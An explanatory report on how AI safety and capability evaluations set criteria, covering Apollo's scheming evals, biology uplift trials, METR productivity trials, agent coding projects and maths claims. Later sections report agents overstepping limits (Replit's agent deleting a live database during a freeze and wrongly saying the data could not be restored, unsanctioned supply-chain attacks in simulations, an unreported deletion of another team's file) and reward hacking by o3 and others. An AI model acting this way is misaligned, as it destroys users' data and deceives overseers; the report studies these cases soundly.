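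This is how an early warning should work, because the company began to prepare before it had to decide whether a finished model was too dangerous. But the company can learn little from an alert about how much of the buffer is left. More capable successors to the model that set it off will probably set it off too, so the company needs a harder test to tell whether they are closer to the critical level.

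Google DeepMind also changed the list of dangers in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. It added a level for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking in its main framework five months earlier. It also expanded the discussion of models that might resist human control. METR included this version in its comparison of twelve policies.

### Apollo's test of early warnings

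A safety buffer works only if scores on the warning test rise together with the dangerous ability. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks this by comparing two sets of tests. The first set, built in May 2024, measures two abilities that Apollo thought a model would need for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. The second set, published in December 2024, tests for scheming itself.

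One of the earlier abilities was reasoning about oneself. In a task from a Google DeepMind paper, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, which requires noticing that a filter scrambles the word and changing the filter. The other was keeping track of what someone else knows. In one task, the model orders party supplies without letting the user find out the sex of their baby. The later tests give a model a goal, let it discover that its developers want something else, and record whether it deceives or undermines them.

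Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models, in easy, medium and hard versions that gave the model different numbers of hints. It then tried ten possible thresholds on the early tests against ten on the scheming tests at each difficulty, looking for a pair that would have worked as an early warning. Some pairs rarely missed a scheming model, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that almost no model could reach it. Apollo judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

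The early tests also explained little of the variation in scheming scores, probably because they mostly measured general ability. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a general index of model intelligence. For the scheming tests, the correlation was 0.41 and not statistically significant. Squaring these figures suggests that general ability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the early scores but only a sixth in the scheming scores. Apollo points out that whether a model schemes depends on its inclinations as well as its skill, so a test of skill alone could not fully predict the results.

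The easy versions gave somewhat useful warnings, while the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Without hints, solving the filter task depends on a single unusual insight, that something is altering the model's output. Even very capable models often failed to check for this and scored zero. A company using such a test as an alarm would have been reassured by that score.

Apollo describes this study as small and informal, and it covers only one kind of danger. It also benefited from hindsight. A company choosing a threshold in May 2024 could not have known which pair would work best in December, so a real alarm would probably have done worse.

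The finding matters less for an alert set at a lower score on a test of the dangerous skill itself. Google DeepMind's cyber alert is closer to this, because its tests involve hacking. The finding matters more for the risk that a model undermines human control, where companies often test abilities that scheming would require and hope these appear first. Apollo recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly where possible, and checking old warning tests against later results.

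### Precision, level and validity

Outsiders can tell that a company broke its rule only if the rule is precise enough. xAI's limit was, although it didn't specify which instructions and which version of a model the test should cover. Google DeepMind's critical levels are much less precise, so outsiders depend more on the company's explanation of why a model hasn't reached them.

How strict a rule is depends on where its limit is set. xAI could have met its MASK limit and still released models that lied on almost half the questions. A loose limit is the easiest fault to correct, because the company only has to change the number, and anyone can see whether the change made it stricter or looser.

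Validity, or whether the test measures the danger, is harder to judge from a framework and a score. Lowering xAI's limit to 5% would have required more honest models but would not have shown that they were easier to control. A stricter alert on Apollo's hardest tasks would still have missed models that scored zero. To find such a fault, a company has to keep its old scores and compare them with how its models later behave. That is much harder if the company changes the test between models, as xAI did twice in 2026.

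## Randomized trials of biology novices and software developers

Tests like MASK measure a model on its own. Companies also want to know what people can do with a model that they could not do without it. The most direct way to find out is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare their results. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, but the researchers still have to choose which outcomes to count. Four trials published between January 2024 and February 2026 show how much the timing of that choice matters.

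### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, all with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 got a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI hoped the trial could become a "tripwire", a test that would warn it when a model made information about creating biological threats much easier to get.

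GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were similar. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

That last finding depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had five outcome measures, five tasks and two groups of people, for 50 possible comparisons. If a model were useless and the comparisons independent, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, a difference had to be so large that chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 trials. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed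 only total accuracy, which would have required no correction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, called the footnote's reasoning "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction is for researchers who search through many measures without a clear hypothesis, whereas the main question in this study was obviously whether the model makes people more accurate. He guessed that the mistake was not deliberate. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also said that the critics objected mainly to the correction. He added that even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement, because participants only had to find information, not make anything.

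Both analyses are defensible. Total accuracy is the more natural test of the study's question, but Marcus proposed it after the footnote had shown how it would come out. OpenAI had good reason to correct for 50 comparisons, but it had so many partly because it named no primary endpoint. Naming one before the trial would have settled which analysis to use. Because OpenAI didn't, readers can't tell which analysis it would have accepted without knowing the results.

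Statisticians make significance hard to reach in drug trials because the company gains from a significant result. An AI company testing for danger gains from a null result, which the same strictness makes more likely. With 25 people in each group, a single uncorrected test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.7 standard deviations. After a correction for 50 tests, the gain would have to be nearly 1.2 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. OpenAI itself wrote that missed dangers may be far worse than false alarms in this kind of evaluation. It could not easily recruit more people, partly because each new participant would learn something about creating biological threats.

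Statistical significance would not have shown whether a gain of 0.88 matters. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it treated as a level of concern. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. Results were similar for a cut-off of 7, and too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful comparison. OpenAI did not say when it chose 8, and it listed how developers could set such thresholds in advance as an open question.

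### Anthropic's planning trial

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic said it had "pre-registered" an average score of 80% as a sign that a model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, although it did not link to a public record. It had also derived two limits on uplift from an analysis of the threat. Uplift in this trial is the average score of the group with the model divided by that of the group without it. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was about 2.1.

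Outsiders learned the limits and the result for that model at the same time. But Anthropic kept the same two limits for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when they had already been public for three months. In the new trial, Anthropic reported that the control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53.

Opus 4's result was within the limit as written, and every participant had made critical errors. Anthropic still judged the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

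The small size of the trial supports that decision. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so a single control participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have reduced that group's average to 22.5% and raised the uplift to exactly 2.8. Anthropic also had evidence from two long virology tasks that Opus 4 worked through by itself. Its best-of-five score on one was 83%, and Anthropic had published 80% with the previous model as the level above which this kind of test would count in favour of ASL-3.

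The upper limit of 5 was less useful because it was impossible to reach. A score can't exceed 100%, so with a control average of 25% the largest possible uplift is 4. For Opus 4, Anthropic added an alternative upper limit, a raw gain of 80 percentage points, which would have required an average score of 105%. The limits came from thinking about real attempts, where success without help may be much rarer than 25%. When Anthropic applied these limits to graded plans, only the lower one could affect the verdict.

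Deloitte had also updated its grading rubric between the two rounds. Under the new rubric, the uplift of the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet model fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 by the same proportion, the result would have been about 3.5, well above the limit. Checking this would require regrading the Opus 4 plans. The new rubric may be better, and outsiders could notice the problem only because Anthropic disclosed the older model's new figure. The change probably didn't affect Anthropic's decision, because the company did not treat 2.53 as a pass, but it would have mattered if Anthropic had applied the limit mechanically.

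### Active Site's laboratory trial

Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a weak substitute for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of laboratory work itself, run by the research organisation Active Site. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used no dangerous pathogens.

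The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The primary endpoint, registered before participants began, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed all three.

| Measure | Result | Status |
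|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Primary endpoint |
| Cell culture task completed | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without (p = 0.059) | Secondary endpoint |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without (p = 0.025) | Planned supporting analysis |
| Progress through the steps of four tasks | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Exploratory analysis |
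| Effect on a typical task | Success 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 | Post hoc model |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The third row meets that standard. A team free to choose its headline after seeing the results could have accurately announced that AI helps novices grow cells, and could have added that the AI group was six days faster at that task.

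Hong and colleagues instead open their results with the primary endpoint and label the pooled model "post-hoc" in its heading. They mark the subgroup analyses as exploratory and say which ones they planned before learning who was in which group. They conclude that AI did not substantially increase completion of the whole sequence but was associated with a modest benefit. Readers can tell from the labels that the claim of a modest benefit relies on the weaker kinds of evidence.

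Naming a primary endpoint also let them avoid OpenAI's problem with multiple comparisons, because their main conclusion depends on one test and needs no correction. They did not correct the four secondary tests either, arguing that each measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, which the cell culture result misses even among people who attended regularly. That matters less than it did for OpenAI because the trial's main conclusion does not depend on the cell culture result.

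### Changes made without knowing who had AI

The team changed its plan several times. On the second day, after few people had passed the preliminary task, it added an easier standard that let people move on. It lowered one yield requirement before anyone had submitted a sample for it. After the trial, it cut the yield that counted as success in the virus production task to a fifth of the original, because it could give participants only small amounts of material. It also replaced its registered statistical test, which is unreliable when successes are so rare.

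When the team made the last two changes, it could already see that few people were succeeding. But it made them before unblinding, when researchers learn which participants received the treatment. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff graded them in mixed batches without knowing which group they came from. The team could therefore make success easier, but it had no way to know which group would benefit.

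Blinding makes some late changes much safer, and AI companies could use it too. When Deloitte's rubric needed updating, graders could have agreed on the new version using a mixed set of plans, without knowing which model had helped with each one. But a company can't blind itself this way when it rewords a capability threshold while one finished model is waiting for release.

### What the forecasts add

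In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated how many participants would complete the core tasks. They expected 12% to do so without AI (about 9 people) and 27% with it (about 21 people). In the trial, 5 people completed the tasks without AI and 4 with it.

Such records protect against hindsight bias. The forecasts show that informed people expected a large benefit, even though many people who know the result will find it obvious that a chatbot can't teach someone to handle cells, and will remember having thought so. The forecasts also help identify what was surprising. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI, but the trial did not rule out their prediction that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. For the primary endpoint, it estimated a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence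 interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is wide because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result of 5.2% against 6.6% is therefore weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. A company that had fixed "no significant difference" as its safety criterion would have passed, and a smaller trial would have made passing even easier. A better criterion would require the top of the interval to fall below a stated level of uplift. The top of this interval, 2.62, is just under the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. But Anthropic had derived its limit for a different trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result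 to estimate the worst case. Their participants were beginners, the models dated from mid-2025, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR used the same safeguards against hindsight to study programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. One developer, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

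The developers first described each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. The outcome was the total time they reported spending, including time on any revisions after another developer reviewed the code.

Fixing the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can change what counts as a task. A developer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one piece of work into three. Earlier workplace studies counted lines of code, saved changes or submitted pieces of work, and found gains of 14% to 51%. METR would also have reported a large gain if it had measured output by lines of code. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected the task to take, but the tasks took 19% longer.

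METR calculated this figure by adjusting for difficulty, dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it, and subtracting one. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes when AI was allowed.

| Who estimated the effect of AI | When | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | Without knowing the result | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | Without knowing the result | 38% less |
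| The developers | Before the coin flips | 24% less |
| The developers | After the trial | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | After the trial | 19% more |

Although METR offered the economists and machine learning experts money for accurate predictions, their forecasts were further from the truth than the developers'. The developers' second estimate is the most useful for judging other evidence about AI and productivity, because they had just spent months on these tasks and still believed that AI had saved them time. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, so their error was mainly about how AI affected their speed.

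The forecasts also improved the measurement. By chance, the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder. METR used the developers' predictions to adjust for this, which reduced the estimated slowdown from 34% to 19%. If the developers had estimated each task's difficulty afterwards, the time it took might have influenced their estimates.

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size. They found evidence against six others, including cheating and the choice of statistical method. They cautioned that people working on small or unfamiliar projects might well be faster with AI, and that better models could speed up even these developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of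 evidence on programming with AI, counts this as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers.

### Why the follow-up stopped working

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It used almost the same design and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable and that it would have to change the design.

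The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

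For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, five would still take an hour and the other five only 15 minutes. Doing all ten would take 600 minutes without AI and 375 with it, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, METR will measure no saving, even though it randomizes the remaining tasks and does the arithmetic correctly.

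METR had made recruitment harder by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Its measurements of the time spent on each task were also becoming less reliable. In early 2025, it was fairly clear how long a developer spent on a task. By the end of the year, some developers were running several AI agents at once and working on one task while an agent handled another, and they found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

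In the raw results, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the trial are those AI helps most. It describes its data as very weak evidence of how much larger the savings are.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks for which developers had recorded forecasts of a substantial speed-up. This supports METR's explanation, since removing more such tasks would lower the average speed-up. The check is only partial, however, because the data don't include tasks that developers never submitted.

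Other recent evidence is more plentiful but harder to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about the value of their work as well as their speed, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Building a dashboard with AI in one hour instead of ten does not save nine hours if nobody would have built it by hand. Respondents' median estimates were that AI made them about three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. In METR's first trial, participants' own estimates were wrong even about whether AI helped.

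Company records avoid that problem but again require choosing what to count. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. A firm would call this an improvement if it had chosen individual output as its test of success, but might not if it had chosen software reliability.

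### Changing the measure and changing the design

After seeing its results, METR called them unreliable and said the truth was probably more favourable to AI. A company explaining away an unwelcome test score might do the same. The two cases differ in what prompted the change and in what the researchers did with the old data.

METR described a problem with which developers and tasks entered the trial. It learned of the problem from surveys and refusals to take part, and the problem would have existed whether the estimated time saving was 4% or 40%. Someone who changes a measure to suit a result usually has no such independent evidence, and would have kept the measure if the result had been better.

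METR also did not draw a new conclusion from the old data. It published the raw estimates and the dataset, said which way it thought they were biased, and declined to estimate the true effect. If METR had instead decided after its first trial that lines of code were the better measure, it would have turned a 19% slowdown into a 47% gain without collecting any new data. There might have been sensible arguments for using lines of code, but the result would still have depended on a change made after the data were in.

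This distinction doesn't remove all suspicion, because METR announced the problem after seeing the estimates and might have examined its participants less closely if the results had matched its expectations. It could have reduced this doubt by deciding beforehand to treat the trial as invalid if, for example, more than a fifth of developers said they were withholding tasks. Researchers often set criteria for success in advance, and they could set criteria for an invalid test at the same time. In a safety evaluation, they might decide to void a low score if the model refused many of the questions or showed signs of underperforming on purpose.

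METR is considering several new designs. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade people to accept working without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but the work would be less like their own. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce this problem, but fewer people might agree to take part, and METR would need more of them to detect the same effect. Each design would measure something slightly different from what the original trial measured, so a future speed-up of, for example, 30% would not mean that developers had improved by 49 percentage points since early 2025.

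## Agent projects with and without a fixed test of success

By early 2026, AI companies were letting teams of agents work on one large program for a week or more without anyone checking each step. Whoever runs such a project has to decide what would count as a successful program, ideally before the agents start. Two projects announced within a month of each other differed greatly in this respect.

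### A compiler and a browser

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini first specified in writing that the agents had to build an optimising C compiler from scratch, without relying on other software. It had to compile Linux, support several kinds of processor, and be compatible with GCC, a standard compiler. He had given earlier Claude models the same project, and the best of them produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

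The coding company Cursor announced its web browser in January 2026. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works" after a week without human intervention. His post drew more than 6 million views.

| | Anthropic's compiler | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds at once |
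| Time | Two weeks | One week |
| Code | 100,000 lines | More than a million lines |
| Resources | About 2.1 billion tokens, costing just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens |
| How the operator judged progress | Existing test suites and real programs | A judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was complete |

The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor, as well as the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. Other people wrote these programs and tests for their own purposes, so Carlini could not have shaped them to suit his agents.

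Carlini kept changing the tests the agents used. When new features began to break old ones, he added stricter automatic checks. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. These changes helped the agents find mistakes but did not change the final requirement. The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, since Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment.

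Carlini's requirements were specific, so readers can see which ones the compiler missed. On x86 processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. This code must fit within 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Carlini says Claude "simply cheats here". For his demonstration, he also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that finish a program after compilation. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with none. The compiler met the requirement to compile Linux but fell short on independence and optimisation, as Carlini himself reported.

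Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, also reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises his review and describes him as generally impressed.

Cursor's browser drew more criticism. Developers who downloaded the code in the first days reported that it did not compile. Others disputed that the agents had built it from scratch, because it used existing components, including parts of the open-source browser engine Servo. Cursor then repaired the build and added instructions, and Willison got the browser running and published screenshots. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), his interview with the engineer behind the browser, treats it as a research project on coordinating agents.

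Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* gives the same purpose, and a company can learn a lot about coordination from a browser that barely runs. The public claim was the problem, because almost any result would satisfy "kind of works". Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes a judge agent's decision as the last step of each cycle, but outsiders could not check those decisions. Cursor could have promised that the published version would compile on an ordinary computer and pass a stated percentage of the Web Platform Tests, a public test suite that browser makers share. It had used hundreds of times as many tokens as Carlini, so the extra checking would have added comparatively little to its costs.

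### Ten Erdős problems

Success seems easier to define in mathematics, since a proof is either correct or not. But a claim to have solved an open problem also depends on what "open" means.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", The Decoder reported. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects these problems, which were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had in fact found published papers that already contained the solutions. According to Slashdot, Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that his site listed a problem as open if he personally knew of no paper that solved it.

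Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim, deleted his too and said people had misunderstood him. Marcus did not believe this explanation, but it is possible, because another OpenAI researcher had used the narrower phrase "listed as open". Finding ten overlooked papers was useful to Bloom's site. But OpenAI staff announced the result before checking whether the problems were unsolved in the ordinary sense, which they could have done by messaging Bloom.

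Bloom's list had another weakness as a test. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. An AI system might solve an unintended, easy version, and someone would then have to decide whether it counted. Bloom was in a better position to judge than a company with a result to announce.

OpenAI took more care the next time, in May 2026, when it announced that a model had settled an 80-year-old math problem. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company also published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom.

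### First Proof's encrypted answers

Researchers can avoid the Erdős mistake by using problems whose solutions nobody has published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten such questions from their own research in February 2026. They had already solved all ten, and they posted the answers in encrypted form a week before revealing them. The encryption kept AI systems from finding the answers online and kept the organisers from quietly replacing an answer after seeing what the systems produced.

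The organisers said that they had no formal grading scheme and that people should not treat the questions as a benchmark. A problem can have several valid proofs, so an expert has to read each attempt, using the encrypted answer only as a guide. They also had no way to enforce their request for complete transcripts.

OpenAI's attempts show how much this left open. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that was still in training and improved during the week. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, then decided it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It still thought at least five proofs were likely to be correct.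 But OpenAI admitted that its process was "not as clean as we would like", and nobody can say how many problems the model would have solved alone.

The organisers had the same difficulties with other entries. According to Harvard FAS, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much of the work people had done.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fixed much more for the second batch, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran all the tests themselves, on systems that had to use publicly available models and work without help for at most 24 hours. They turned down offers to test companies' best internal models, so the results cover only what the public could use. Thirty expert referees graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, rating each as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions,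 or rejected.

Even these four grades needed clarification during the grading, when some referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The organisers told them to choose "minor" only if they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix the error that they would not need to see the correction. The distinction decided whether a solution passed, and the organisers clarified it after the solutions had come in. But the referees knew the systems only by random animal names, so they could not use the clarification to favour one. Active Site's biology trial had protected its late changes in a similar way.

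The organisers also told the referees that a correct, comprehensible solution should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Three systems therefore passed problem 2 despite closely following a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, without proper credit. One copied his terminology and labels, which would probably have led a journal to reject it immediately. An earlier announcement, Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*, had described the grade as "publishable with minor revisions", and it is hard to call a solution publishable when it copies someone's work without naming them. The final rule makes sense for measuring mathematical ability, but it makes a pass mean less than the announcement suggested.

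Every author registered beforehand how difficult a problem was and what was new in its solution. Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Readers can therefore see that the systems did roughly what Schwartz thought a good graduate student could do with his paper in hand, not the work that had taken him about four years.

Seven of the ten problems got a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. The best system scored six according to Nature, and "six or seven" according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The organisers also published each system's cost. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro once on every problem cost $117, and a more elaborate system from the University of California, Los Angeles, which called the same model many times, cost $4,799.

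### How many problems the model tried

Readers can also learn little about a model's ability from a list of solved problems unless they know how many it attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal version of Astra and reported that finding the solutions cost about $2,000. That figure covers only the problems in the announcement, so it does not show whether the model tried others and failed.

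For a larger release two months later, OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. On October 6, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems attempted. That is a success rate of roughly 9%, or somewhat less counting only complete solutions, since some manuscripts contain only partial progress.

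If the model had succeeded at the same rate in August, about once in every eleven attempts, and failures had cost as much as successes, the ten results would have cost more than $20,000 to find. The actual rate in August may have been much higher, but the cost of the solved problems alone doesn't show what it was.

OpenAI met some other requests from mathematicians. On September 29, an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI said that the results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to one agent. It identified two results that had not followed the standard procedure. The group had also asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, and OpenAI's release did not meet that request.

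Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This is about as firm as a criterion can be, because a faulty argument fails the check however persuasive it is. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in a public history and had promised to keep every earlier version online, so the correction did not erase its original claims.

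### A freeze that the agent could break

The criteria discussed so far apply to what an agent produces. Task scope is what the agent may access or change while it works, and an agent can exceed that scope even when everyone agrees on its limits.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business network SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

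Lemkin gave a clear instruction in advance, and two outsiders would agree that the agent violated it. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent kept its write access to the live database. If Replit had given the agent read-only access during the freeze, the database would have rejected the command, however the agent interpreted the instruction.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also worked on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Both measures limit what the agent can do instead of relying on it to follow a request.

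Carlini used the same approach for his compiler. He switched off the prompts for human approval of an agent's actions, which would be reckless on an ordinary computer. But he ran each agent in a container, an isolated environment, without internet access. When one agent accidentally shut down the program that kept it running, it ended only its own work. He did not enforce the rule against relying on other software, though, and left GCC available to call. Removing GCC from the final x86 test would have exposed the shortcut of calling it by making the test fail.

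Instructions limit an agent even less when the operator leaves it to infer the scope. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulations where the model was told only to complete a cyber evaluation, it attacked targets outside the evaluation more often than its predecessors did. This kind of behaviour had led to the Hugging Face incident.

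Permissions have limits too, because someone has to foresee what to forbid. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. It needed permission to delete files to do the job. A better permission would have stopped it from deleting files in use, but only if an operator had thought of that beforehand. For actions that nobody can undo, it is safer to require approval or keep a backup the agent cannot reach.

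### How to count a run that cheats

An agent can also stay within its permissions and pass a test without doing the task. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it found such cheating in 39 of 128 runs on a set of research engineering tasks. In one run, the model had to make a program faster, but instead it found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned that.

METR usually counts runs that pass by cheating as failures. Evaluators can treat these runs in other ways, and the choice can affect a model's score more than the difference between two models does. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 20 pass by cheating.

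| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% |
| Leave them out | 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 70% |

The best rule depends on what the score is for. A company choosing an agent to do its work should count cheating as failure, because the work was not done. But if an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability does the same, a capable model could look safe, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. If the danger line were 60% in this example, the model would fall below it under METR's rule and above it under the other two. The evaluator could close the loophole and repeat the run, or report the score under both extreme rules. Either is easy to promise beforehand, when the evaluator does not yet know which choice will give the more convenient verdict.

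The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

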